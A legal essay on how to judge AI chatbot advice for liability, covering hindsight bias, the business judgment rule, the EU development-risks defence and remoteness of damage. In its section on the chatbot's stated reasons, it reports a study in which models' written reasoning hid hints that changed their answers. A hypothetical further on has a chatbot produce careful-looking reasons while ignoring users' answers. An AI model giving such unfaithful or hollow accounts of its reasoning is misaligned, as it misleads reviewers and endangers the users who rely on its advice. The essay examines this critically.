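"Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante: Determining Liability in Hindsight" (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports an experiment in which people judged whether a city should take more precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged without knowing the outcome would have done what the city did and taken no further precautions. More than half of those who judged the same decision at a mock trial, knowing that a flood had followed, called it negligent. They also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. Warning participants about hindsight bias made almost no difference.

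The groups were small, and the students decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have. Nobody told them that the claimant had to prove the case. The evidence also made the decision close, which may have enlarged the effect. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years, or about 8%, though never as high as the new bridge. A slightly higher estimate could therefore exceed the 10% threshold. Hindsight would probably change fewer verdicts in a clearer case.

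The experiment also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. But negligence law is supposed to judge defendants by what looked reasonable beforehand, so a careful defendant could still face an unexpected verdict.

The bias also affects experts. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes a study in which physicians and medical students ranked the possible diagnoses in real cases. Of those who didn't know the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it first, compared with 50% of those who knew it and tried to answer as if they didn't. A doctor reviewing Daniel's conversation with the chatbot might also think his illness was easier to spot than it was.

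Accurate statistics wouldn't fully solve the problem. In another study that Peters describes, researchers told participants that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation, then asked them to rate a surgeon's decision to operate. Participants rated the decision higher if they had heard that the patient survived. They already knew the risk, so they must have been judging the surgeon partly on the result, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

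### When negligence starts to work like strict liability

Suppose the chatbot asks its extra question and tells the remaining 9,792 users to rest. About 2 in 10,000 of them have the dangerous illness. A clinic visit costs $150 and an injury $500,000, so sending them all to a clinic would be worthwhile only if more than 3 in 10,000 had the illness. A juror who overestimated the risk by half would therefore call the reply negligent. The developer would owe the two injured users $1 million, as it would under strict liability, and would also be found careless.

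Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, describes how hindsight affected American law on trustees, who invest other people's money. In 1830 a Massachusetts court ruled that trustees should invest as a prudent person would. But judges looked for faults in whichever investments had lost money, even if they were a small part of a diversified portfolio. One court held a trustee liable for failing to foresee the stock market crash of 1929. Trustees were safe if they bought a narrow range of cautious investments, but for anything else they nearly had to guarantee a good result. Rachlinski suggests that even a rigid list of permitted investments might have been less costly than this "de facto strict liability". He allows that the judges may sometimes have suspected dishonesty they couldn't identify, so hindsight may not explain every decision.

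Peters doubts that hindsight bias is as strong in real trials as in experiments, because jurors deliberate together and know that their verdict has consequences. Claimants also face disadvantages, including jurors who distrust their motives, so correcting only the bias that helps them could make verdicts less accurate.

Some warnings have worked better than Kamin and Rachlinski's. In a 1998 study that Peters cites, 57% of mock jurors who knew the outcome found negligence, compared with 29% of those who didn't. The figure fell from 57% to 37% when the defence lawyer told jurors that the claimant wanted them to be a "Monday-morning quarterback" and asked them not to second-guess the defendants. Another experiment removed about two-thirds of the bias by making participants estimate the chances of other outcomes and suggest one of their own. Kamin and Rachlinski only asked people to think about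 other outcomes, which may be why their warning failed.

Rachlinski thinks exercises like these are too unlike ordinary trials for courts to adopt. In his view, courts instead limit the effect of hindsight by keeping later information from the people deciding the case or by applying a standard set beforehand.

### Keeping later knowledge out

In October 1947, two men were paralysed after minor operations at an English hospital. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant. Some phenol had seeped into the anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see, and nobody knew at the time that this could happen. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent.

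Lord Justice Denning pointed out that if the anaesthetists had foreseen invisible cracks, they could have cheaply dyed the phenol deep blue to make any leak obvious. He refused to look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", although leaving out the dye looks careless to anyone who knows about the cracks. A textbook had drawn attention to the danger in 1951, and he said that a hospital that kept using the same method after that warning could expect to lose a negligence claim.

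*Roe* works well when people dispute whether anyone knew about a danger, because a judge can look up when the first warning appeared. It is less useful in a case like Duluth's, where everyone knew a flood was possible but disagreed about how likely it was. Daniel's case is similar if doctors already know that his symptoms can indicate a dangerous illness.

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if a defendant makes something safer after an injury, the injured person can't use the change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Suppose the developer adds the extra question a month after Daniel's injury. The jury might take this as an admission that the old version was bad, but a careful developer would also learn from an accident. In 1869 an English judge, Baron Bramwell, rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish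 before". The rule also avoids discouraging repairs.

The rule's limits matter for software because developers change it often. The rule covers only changes made after the injury in the case. If the developer had added the question for some users in April because of an earlier complaint, and Daniel got the old version in May, he could tell the jury about the April change. If the developer denied that asking the question was feasible, he could also use a later change to show that it was. California's state courts have allowed evidence of later design changes in strict product-liability cases since 1974.

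Hiding later information can also remove useful evidence. In *Sherrod v Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who, the officer said, had moved suddenly towards his coat. A majority of a federal appeals court held that the jury shouldn't learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known this when he fired. The dissenting judges answered that the fact could help the jury decide what movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003) similarly distinguishes hindsight bias from rationally using an outcome as evidence of what someone believed beforehand.

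### Fixing the standard beforehand

A court doesn't need to estimate how likely an injury looked beforehand if it only has to check whether the defendant followed a rule that already existed. The professional standard that Choi suggests borrowing for AI developers works this way, and English courts often apply it to doctors. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants, which had risks of their own. The judge told the jury it was enough for the doctor to have followed a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion, and the jury found for the hospital.

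According to Peters, Rachlinski wants courts to rely on custom in more kinds of cases. Peters would first try measures that favour neither side, such as explaining hindsight bias to jurors, because deference to custom clearly helps defendants. AI developers may also lack settled customs for a court to apply.

A developer, regulator or professional body could still write a specific rule in advance, such as "ask the extra question whenever a user reports these symptoms". A reviewer could check Daniel's transcript against that rule without estimating any probabilities. But whoever writes the rule has to make the difficult judgement beforehand. If the rule omits a question that any competent adviser would ask, a chatbot can follow it perfectly and still give a bad answer.

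### How courts judge company directors

The business judgment rule gives company directors the strongest protection against hindsight. When a decision loses money, shareholders may sue the directors, usually on the company's behalf. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, start by presuming that the directors:

- acted in good faith, honestly believing that the decision would benefit the company
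- had no conflict of interest
- informed themselves before deciding.

Unless the shareholders can disprove one of these, the court won't ask whether the decision was reasonable. It will intervene only in extreme cases, such as a decision with no rational business purpose. If the shareholders do overcome the presumption, the directors generally have to show that the transaction was fair to the company.

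Judge Ralph Winter gave three reasons for the business judgment rule in *Joy v North* (1982). Shareholders choose to take the risk of bad business decisions, because nobody has to buy a particular share. Lawsuits are a poor way to evaluate those decisions, since directors often have to act quickly on incomplete information, and years later a court can't easily reconstruct what they faced. And shareholders would suffer if fear of lawsuits made directors too cautious, because larger profits usually involve larger risks.

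Winter illustrated the last point with two investments. The first has a 40% chance of gaining 15, a 40% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 13, so its average return is 3.8. The second can't lose money, but its average return is only 3.4. Shareholders who spread their money across many companies should want directors to choose the first. A court that judged by results would punish directors for that choice one time in five.

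Despite the rule, the court let the shareholders continue their suit over a bank's heavy lending to a property developer. Winter said the rule didn't protect conflicts of interest, decisions from which the company could gain nothing, or a prolonged failure to supervise the business.

In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had acted in good faith, but held that they had been grossly negligent in not informing themselves before approving its sale. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. The other directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after he had spoken for twenty minutes. They hadn't read the agreement, and nobody had given them a study of what the company was worth.

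Shareholders were offered well above the market price, so the sale might have passed a standard based on outcomes. The court condemned it because the directors had no sound basis for thinking that $55 was enough. Rachlinski notes that many commentators criticised the ruling and that Delaware's legislature acted to change its effect. A 1986 statute lets companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness.

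Citigroup had a clause of this kind when it lost billions of dollars on investments tied to subprime mortgages. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), shareholders said the directors had ignored clear warnings, such as the collapse of several mortgage lenders. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed these claims, though he let the shareholders challenge a generous departure package for the chief executive. The warnings were mostly public signs that the market was getting worse, and they didn't show that the directors had knowingly neglected their duties. He thought it almost impossible for a court to determine in hindsight whether directors had evaluated a business risk properly. The result depended on the charter clause as well as the business judgment rule, because under the clause carelessness wouldn't have been enough for damages.

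### A business judgment rule for AI outputs

A reviewer applying a similar rule to Daniel's answer would examine only the record up to the chatbot's reply. It would include Daniel's messages, the developer's instructions to the chatbot and any documents the chatbot had consulted. The reviewer would check whether the chatbot had asked for information worth having and whether its reasons supported its advice. The reviewer would also look for conflicts of interest, such as whether the developer earned money when the chatbot kept Daniel in the conversation or recommended a particular treatment. Good faith is harder to apply to a chatbot, because AI programs lack human intentions, but a reviewer could ask whether the developer had acted honestly.

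Hindsight is easier to rule out when reviewing AI outputs than in a lawsuit. A developer can give a reviewer both Ruth's and Daniel's transcripts without revealing who recovered. Their messages are identical, so the reviewer can't favour Ruth's answer because of how her case turned out. A court can't hide the outcome so completely. Legal scholars have suggested holding trials in two stages, so that jurors decide about fault before they hear about the injuries, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that jurors could remain unaware that an accident had happened. A reviewer who reads a mixture of harmless and harmful cases can't infer that harm occurred just from being asked to review a case.

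The chatbot's stated reasons are less reliable than the rest of the record. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave AI models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. A reviewer can therefore use the stated reasons to judge whether the advice makes sense, but shouldn't assume they explain how the model produced it.

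### Shareholders, users and strangers

The business judgment rule was designed for claims by shareholders. Winter noted that a driver who misjudges a distance and injures a pedestrian will probably have to pay damages, whereas a director who misjudges the market rarely will. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot hasn't agreed to share in the profits and losses of the company that runs it. Daniel did choose to use the chatbot, but he can't spread the risk to his health the way an investor can spread financial risk by buying shares in many companies.

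Winter's second reason is also weaker here, because a conversation log preserves much more than most boardroom minutes do. His third reason still partly applies, since a developer that feared every bad result might have its chatbot send everyone to a clinic. But an ordinary negligence standard, fairly applied, already lets the developer avoid that.

Even corporate law gives directors less discretion where safety is involved. *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the manufacturer's directors because he alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

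These differences suggest keeping the rule's focus on the record and dropping its leniency. A reviewer should consider only what the chatbot and its developer knew or could have found out, but should still ask whether the reply was reasonable, not merely rational. The psychologist Hal Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani reached a similar conclusion about medicine. Peters reports that they considered judging doctors by a standard like the business judgment rule, but rejected it and recommended two-stage trials.

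### Good records and bad answers

Rachlinski warns that rules about process give people too much incentive to create an elaborate paper trail. He also suspects that knowing the outcome can affect how courts judge the process itself, since almost any investigation looks too short after a disaster.

A chatbot can produce a record of careful deliberation with far less effort than a board can. Suppose it asks all 10,000 users the extra question, writes a thoughtful paragraph about each answer and then tells everyone to rest. Every transcript shows that it gathered information and gave reasons. But it has ignored the 208 answers that called for a clinic visit, and all ten people with the dangerous illness are injured, just as if it had never asked.

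A reviewer who compared the advice with the users' answers would find the mistake without knowing who had been injured, whereas checking only that the chatbot had asked the question would lead the reviewer to pass all 10,000 replies. The reviewer could also rerun a conversation with a different answer to the question and see whether the advice changed, which no court can do with a decision by a board of directors.

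## Whether risks nobody could have known should excuse a developer

Nobody in 1947 knew about the danger that injured the patients in *Roe*, so the hospital's ignorance was excusable and defeated their negligence claim. The outcome is less obvious under strict product liability, because a manufacturer pays for a defect however careful it was. European legislators and American judges have had to decide whether manufacturers should also pay for defects that nobody could have discovered.

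### The development-risks defence

In 1985 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted a directive that required member states to make producers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. A product was defective if it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect. But under the development-risks defence in Article 7(e), a producer owed nothing if it could prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation.

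Britain implemented the directive in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) explains that the Act followed the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and that defences such as this one were meant to avoid inhibiting innovation. That aim conflicts with compensating victims. In 1978 a British royal commission had advised against the defence because it might leave the victims of another thalidomide uncompensated.

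The Act also worded the defence differently from the directive. Under the Act, the defence depended on whether a producer of the same kind of product "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission thought this would let a producer rely on what was normal in its trade, which would amount to a negligence test. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice rejected the challenge because no British court had read the Act that way. The court also explained that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced in any industry, whatever the producer itself knew, provided that knowledge was accessible at the time.

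Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. A European manufacturer couldn't be expected to know about it. But Tesauro would expect the manufacturer to consider a warning from a single expert, even if most other experts disagreed.

This test is demanding for an AI developer. If one academic paper available free online had described a failure before the chatbot's release, the developer could hardly call the failure undiscoverable, even if no company had acted on the paper. Choi's version of negligence would be more lenient, because he wouldn't expect developers to use research that few people had put into practice. A rival company's confidential test results probably wouldn't count against the developer under either approach.

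### Knowing the risk but not the unit

In *A and others v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued because transfusions had infected them with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could reliably identify the infected bags. The blood authorities argued that they couldn't have discovered the defect in any particular bag.

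Mr Justice Burton held the blood suppliers liable. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* reports that he refused to treat the unavoidability of the risk as relevant to whether the blood was defective. He also held that the development risks defence didn't apply, because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect it in individual products. On his reasoning, a producer that knows about a risk and keeps supplying the product is liable for the resulting harm. His decision matched a 1995 German decision about a child injured when a mineral-water bottle with an undetectable crack exploded.

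Suppose tests show that a chatbot invents a drug dose in one conversation in 50,000, and nobody can predict which one. A user who receives an invented dose is in much the same position as a patient who receives an infected bag, and on Burton's reasoning the developer has no development-risks defence. The same goes for the two people whose dangerous illness the chatbot misses after asking its extra question. Nobody could have identified them, but the developer knew that about 2 in 9,792 would be wrongly sent home.

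A developer that loses the defence can still win the case, because the injured person has to show that the product was defective. Burton thought patients were entitled to expect clean blood partly because nobody had warned the public about the infection, whereas most people have heard that chatbots make mistakes. English judges in two later cases about hip implants disagreed with his refusal to consider whether a risk was avoidable. A court that followed them could decide that a chatbot which asks every question worth asking isn't defective, so the developer wouldn't need the defence.

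The harder issue is how broadly to describe the risk the developer knew about. Every developer knows that its model will produce some false answers. If that knowledge ruled out the defence, no developer could ever use it, even for a failure unlike any researchers had seen. If the defence were ruled out only when the developer knew that this user would receive this false answer, developers could use it nearly every time, which is the argument Burton rejected.

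The defence should depend on whether the developer knew enough to look for this kind of failure. A developer who knows that chatbots invent facts has reason to test what they say about drug doses, but that knowledge gives it no reason to suspect that symptoms every doctor considers harmless are the first sign of an undiscovered disease. If Daniel had that disease, the mistake was in medical knowledge rather than in the chatbot, and the defence should succeed.

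Many failures fall between these two. For example, a chatbot might give correct doses until a user writes the decimal point as a comma, as people do in much of Europe. Nobody noticed the fault before release, but anyone who tried a comma would have. The English Court of Appeal considered a similar excuse in *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), where an elastic strap on a pushchair accessory sprang back and its buckle badly damaged a boy's eye. The company said it had heard of no such accident. The court refused the defence because a simple test would have revealed the danger, and the absence of accident reports did not count as a gap in scientific knowledge.

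That reasoning covers the decimal comma, but taken literally it would cover too much. The right message can reveal almost any fault in a chatbot, and no tester can try every message. To be fair to the developer, a court should ask whether the testing methods of the time would probably have revealed the fault.

### The 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so the two will operate together for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

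The new directive defines software as a product. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Parliament and Council say this includes AI systems used over the internet. They add that information isn't a product, so developers can still argue that a complaint about a chatbot's words is about information. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

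Article 11 keeps the development-risks defence, and the manufacturer still has to prove it. The recitals confirm that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the manufacturer's own. But under another recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. This could narrow the defence considerably for AI, because a claimant could argue that every large language model fits that description. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but can't override its articles, so a court would probably use this one to reject the general excuse that AI is unpredictable, while still allowing the defence for dangers that were undiscoverable.

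Article 18 lets member states depart from the defence. A state that already makes manufacturers pay for undiscoverable defects can keep doing so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also introduce such a rule for specific product categories if the rule serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. The state must normally wait up to six months while the Commission considers the proposal.

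The directive takes effect through national laws, which many countries have been slow to pass. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation and twelve that had published no draft. Germany, which had a draft, published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Spain was still at an early stage that month. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

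In August, Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, listed nine countries that were keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, some with exceptions. For example, according to Reed Smith, Germany excludes genetically engineered products from the defence and Hungary limits it for medicines. Finland has never had the defence and plans to continue without it. A Finnish user injured by an undiscoverable defect in a chatbot could therefore recover compensation when a Swedish user with the same injury could not.

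The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. The Law Commission opened a consultation on product liability on 8 October 2026 and provisionally proposes to keep the defence, with changes to make it work for digital products, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026).

### How American courts changed direction

In *Beshada v Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn them that insulation could make them ill. The manufacturers said that nobody had known about the danger to people handling insulation until the 1960s. The Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected this defence. As in the Wade-Keeton test, it treated the manufacturers as if they had known what was discovered later, so they could be liable for failing to give a warning that, on their own account, nobody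 could have written at the time.

The judges gave three reasons. Manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices. Liability would encourage safety research, and what anyone knows about an industry's products depends partly on how much research the industry funds. And a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would be expensive and would confuse jurors.

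Two years later, in *Feldman v Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court confined *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because of an antibiotic she took as a small child. The court held that a drug company had to warn only about dangers it knew or should have known about. But it made the company prove that information about the danger hadn't been available, and judged the company by what an expert in the field would have known. Once a company learned of a danger, it had to warn doctors as soon as was reasonably feasible.

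California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Anderson v Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, said he had breathed asbestos dust while working at a naval shipyard. The court allowed the manufacturer to argue that the best scientific knowledge generally accepted at the time hadn't revealed the danger. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer would otherwise become an insurer of its products.

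The court in *Anderson* still distinguished strict liability from negligence. If a careful company reasonably decided that a known risk was too small to mention, a jury could excuse it in a negligence case but still find in a strict liability case that the product needed a warning. The decision concerned only warnings and didn't overrule what the same court had said in *Barker* about judging designs with hindsight.

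The Californian test is easier for a manufacturer to meet than the European one. Suppose a single accessible study had linked Daniel's symptoms to a dangerous illness, and most doctors had rejected it. The developer would struggle to show under the European test that the danger was undiscoverable, but could argue under the Californian test that the finding wasn't generally accepted.

### Is ignorance a good excuse?

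The strongest argument for excusing the developer is that liability for an unknowable danger can't improve the product that caused it. If nobody knew that Daniel's symptoms could be serious, no developer could have known that the extra question was worth asking. Insurers also find it hard to price a risk nobody has identified, and a company that can't insure itself may keep a useful product off the market. Even Fletcher would accept this kind of ignorance as an excuse.

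But Daniel couldn't have known about it either. If the developer owes him nothing, he bears the whole loss, even though discovering the risk will make the chatbot safer for later users. Keating's argument about enterprises applies here too. A company that releases new technology to millions of people can expect some of them to suffer harm that nobody predicted. It may be able to set money aside for such harm, though estimating how much will be difficult.

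A second objection is that the excuse may reward a company for not looking for risks. This is more serious for AI than it was for asbestos, because doctors outside the asbestos industry could examine sick workers, while only the developer and the people it invites can study a model before its release. The accessible knowledge about the model's behaviour may therefore consist almost entirely of what the developer chose to find out.

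The case for excusing a developer depends largely on whether "unknowable" means that nobody had found the danger or that nobody could have found it. In *Beshada*, the judges said that a hazard was knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with the tests available at the time, even if no scientist had. European law takes a similar approach, since the manufacturer has to prove that the defect could not be discovered. A developer that skipped an obvious test would have trouble proving that the test would have shown nothing, so if courts apply the defence this strictly, developers gain little by staying ignorant of risks.

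A reviewer who is grading only the reply should accept the excuse that nobody could have known the risk, because an illness discovered two years later couldn't have changed what the chatbot said. A legislature could still follow Finland's example and compensate Daniel.

### Release, update or reply

Under the 1985 directive, the relevant state of knowledge is the one that existed when the producer put the product into circulation. That makes sense for a bottle, which the manufacturer can't improve after selling it. But a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it at any time, and the chatbot keeps producing new replies as medical knowledge advances.

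Suppose the developer releases the chatbot in January. In March, researchers publish the first evidence that Daniel's symptoms can indicate a dangerous illness. In June, the developer updates the chatbot to make its tone friendlier. Three people with the illness describe these symptoms to the chatbot, in February, April and July, and it advises each of them to rest. Whether the developer can argue that it could not have known of the risk depends on which date a court or reviewer uses to judge its knowledge.

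| Knowledge judged at | February reply | April reply | July reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Latest update before the reply | Excused | Excused | Not excused |
| Time of the reply | Excused | Not excused | Not excused |

Judging the developer by what could be known at release would excuse it even if the chatbot gave outdated medical advice for years. Using the date of the latest update is better, but the result then depends on a change that had nothing to do with medicine. A developer could keep its excuse only by never updating the chatbot again.

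The new directive partly addresses this problem by distinguishing ordinary updates from substantial modifications, such as those that change a product's original purpose and create a new hazard. According to the recitals, a product counts as newly placed on the market when an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. A substantial modification could therefore bring a chatbot released before December 2026 under the new rules, though a friendlier tone probably wouldn't qualify. The directive also protects developers who improve their products, since a better version doesn't by itself make the previous one defective.

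The directive's definition of control moves the time at which a product is judged closer to the time of the reply. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, even if it doesn't supply any. During that time, it can't escape liability by arguing that a defect in its software, or a lack of updates needed for safety, arose only after release. According to the recitals, the directive imposes no duty to provide updates, so a developer may leave its chatbot unchanged but risks paying for the harm that results.

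The effect of control on the development-risks defence is less clear. Under Article 11, the defect must have been undiscoverable when the product was placed on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The better reading is that if a developer releases a chatbot in January and is still running it in April, research published in March counts in deciding whether the defect was discoverable. The developer could instead read "or" as a choice and rely on what was known in January. But knowledge usually grows, so a developer with a free choice would nearly always pick the release date, and the words about control would have very little effect. The recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control. Article 7 also allows a court to consider when the product left the manufacturer's control in deciding whether it was defective.

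British law may need a similar change. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) includes software among the reasons for reviewing the 1987 Act. Freshfields reports that the Commission is asking whether the defence should change because developers can update products repeatedly.

The time of the reply is the best starting point for judging an individual output, but the developer needs some time to react. Nobody could expect a paper published in the morning to change the advice a chatbot gives that afternoon. How much time is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is and how hard the fix would be. Adding an instruction to ask one more question might take hours, whereas retraining the model could take months. A chatbot that can search the internet may find the March research without an update, so a reviewer could expect its replies to reflect new findings sooner.

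The developer's conduct may need to be judged as of different dates. Its decision to release the chatbot should be judged by what was knowable in January, and its failure to add the question by what became knowable after March. The February reply was acceptable when the chatbot gave it, but the rule in *Feldman* suggests that the developer may have more to do if it still has that conversation. Once the danger is known, it may be able to warn the user before the illness does permanent damage.

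A model that people download and run on their own computers is different, because the developer can't change those copies. The developer may be able to publish a safer version, but under the recitals it would not be liable for a missing safety update if it had supplied the update and the user had failed to install it. A downloaded copy with no internet access could keep giving January's advice indefinitely. In July, a reviewer could fairly mark that advice down as out of date, while accepting that the developer had done all it could by publishing a new version and telling users why they needed it.

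## Which consequences of an output count against it

Even if the developer knew about the danger and carelessly left out the extra question, or a strict liability rule covers the chatbot and makes the developer's care irrelevant, the developer won't have to pay for everything that follows from a reply. Daniel might lose his job because of his injury, and his brother might crash while driving over to look after him. Neither would have happened without the reply, and further consequences could follow for years. An outcome-based standard that counted all of them would measure the family's luck more than the quality of the answer. Courts have had to decide where liability stops in both negligence and strict liability.

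### From a falling board to burning oil

In *Re Polemis* (1921), the English Court of Appeal put almost no limit on which consequences of carelessness counted. Dock workers carelessly let a rope catch some boards on a ship, and one board fell into the hold. It struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could have anticipated the spark, although a falling board could obviously do some damage. The court held the company that had hired the ship liable for all of the damage because the fire was a "direct" result of the carelessness. Foresight mattered only in deciding whether the workers had been careless.

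The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected this rule forty years later. Viscount Simonds gave its judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where welders were refitting another vessel. The works manager stopped the welding, made enquiries and decided it was safe to continue. Two days after the spill, molten metal from the wharf ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire did serious damage. The trial judge found that the ship's operators couldn't reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, which it did, but the wharf's owners made no claim for that.

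The Privy Council held that the operators were not liable in negligence for the fire. In Simonds's view, responsibility depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, not on what is clear only in hindsight. He thought it unjust that a slight act of carelessness with one trivial foreseeable result should make someone pay for every other result, however grave. He also pointed out that the *Polemis* rule treated victims of the same accident differently. The rule would also treat Ruth and Daniel differently if the chatbot carelessly reassured both of them, both went out for a walk, and a car hit each of them. Daniel also suffers the untreated illness, which the developer should have foreseen, so under *Polemis* he could try to add the road accident to his claim, while Ruth, with the same broken leg, would have no claim to add it to.

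One argument for *Polemis* is that if either a careless company or an innocent victim has to bear an unforeseeable loss, many people would choose the company. But the size of that loss has nothing to do with how careless the company was, and a developer whose system holds millions of conversations could be liable for any freak accident that followed a bad reply. Privy Council decisions don't bind English courts, but a 1963 Court of Appeal judgment, available on the free case law database BAILII, already treated *The Wagon Mound* as having replaced the *Polemis* rule.

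### The kind of harm, not its course or its size

A defendant can be liable for an injury even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning one of the boys. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable. Anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and it didn't matter that the burns came from an unexpected explosion.

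Judges don't always agree about what counts as the same kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1963), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of molten chemicals. It didn't cause a splash, which might have burned someone, but a minute or two later the cover reacted with the liquid in a way that scientists hadn't yet described, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that his employer was not liable. *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness* compares the two cases, which are hard to reconcile because both victims were burned by something hot that could foreseeably burn people, yet only one won.

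The size of the harm doesn't have to be foreseeable either. Lawyers call this the thin-skull rule, because someone who carelessly taps a person with an unusually thin skull must pay for the fracture. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a factory worker's lip. The burn triggered a cancer he was already prone to, and he died of it. His employer had to pay for his death because it should have foreseen the burn.

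Under the thin-skull rule, how much a careless developer owes depends heavily on results. The running example puts the average injury at $500,000, and the Hand formula uses that figure because a developer can't know who will type the next message. But if Daniel turns out to be a surgeon whose injury ends his career, his loss might be $3 million, and the developer would owe all of it.

### The loaded gun

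American courts increasingly use a different wording. The harm-within-the-risk rule, in Section 29 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical harm, limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. The Restatement's example is a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a friend's nine-year-old daughter. She drops it and it breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, and the gun wasn't especially heavy, so the hunter isn't liable for the toe.

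Under the Hand formula, leaving out the extra question is negligent because asking it costs $3.12 per conversation and avoids an expected $400 of loss from missed illness. If Ruth goes for a walk after reading the reply and a car hits her, one more question might well have delayed her long enough for the car to pass. But the $400 doesn't include losses from road accidents. Preventing them was not part of the reason the developer should have added the question, so her accident doesn't count against the reply.

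In *The Gun and the Paperweight*, Lee Anne Fennell describes an untaken precaution as a bundle of services, each of which controls a different risk. In her example, someone uses a loaded gun as a paperweight, and it falls on a client's foot. Putting the gun away would have controlled both the risk of it firing and the risk of it falling on someone. She thinks tort law should encourage people to provide only the services that are worth the burden of providing them. On that view, the extra question provides one valuable service, detecting the illness, and one worthless service, changing the minute users leave home.

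The Supreme Court of Iowa adopted section 29 in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, about 38 feet from a country road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a pastor who swerved to avoid it rolled his car. Justice Hecht held that a jury could find that the crash was one of the risks of leaving the pieces unsecured, since strong winds occur in Iowa in September. He explained that in negligence cases the new wording and the older foreseeability test should lead to much the same results. The Restatement's drafters preferred the new wording because "foreseeable" leaves it unclear who had to foresee what, and when.

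The rule also leaves uncertain how broadly to describe the risk. In *Hill v. Damm* (2011), a school bus driver let a thirteen-year-old girl off at the wrong stop, near the business of a man whom the police were investigating for sexually abusing her. He had hired someone to murder her, and both men were later convicted. The trial judge ended the family's case against the bus company, reasoning that its duty was only to guard against further abuse. Iowa's Court of Appeals reversed. Judge Doyle noted that the company knew the girl was in some kind of danger, and that another driver had said at the time that the man would kill her. A jury could therefore describe the risk as physical harm from this man. Doyle suggested that an attack by an unrelated killer, or by a stray dog, would probably have fallen outside that risk.

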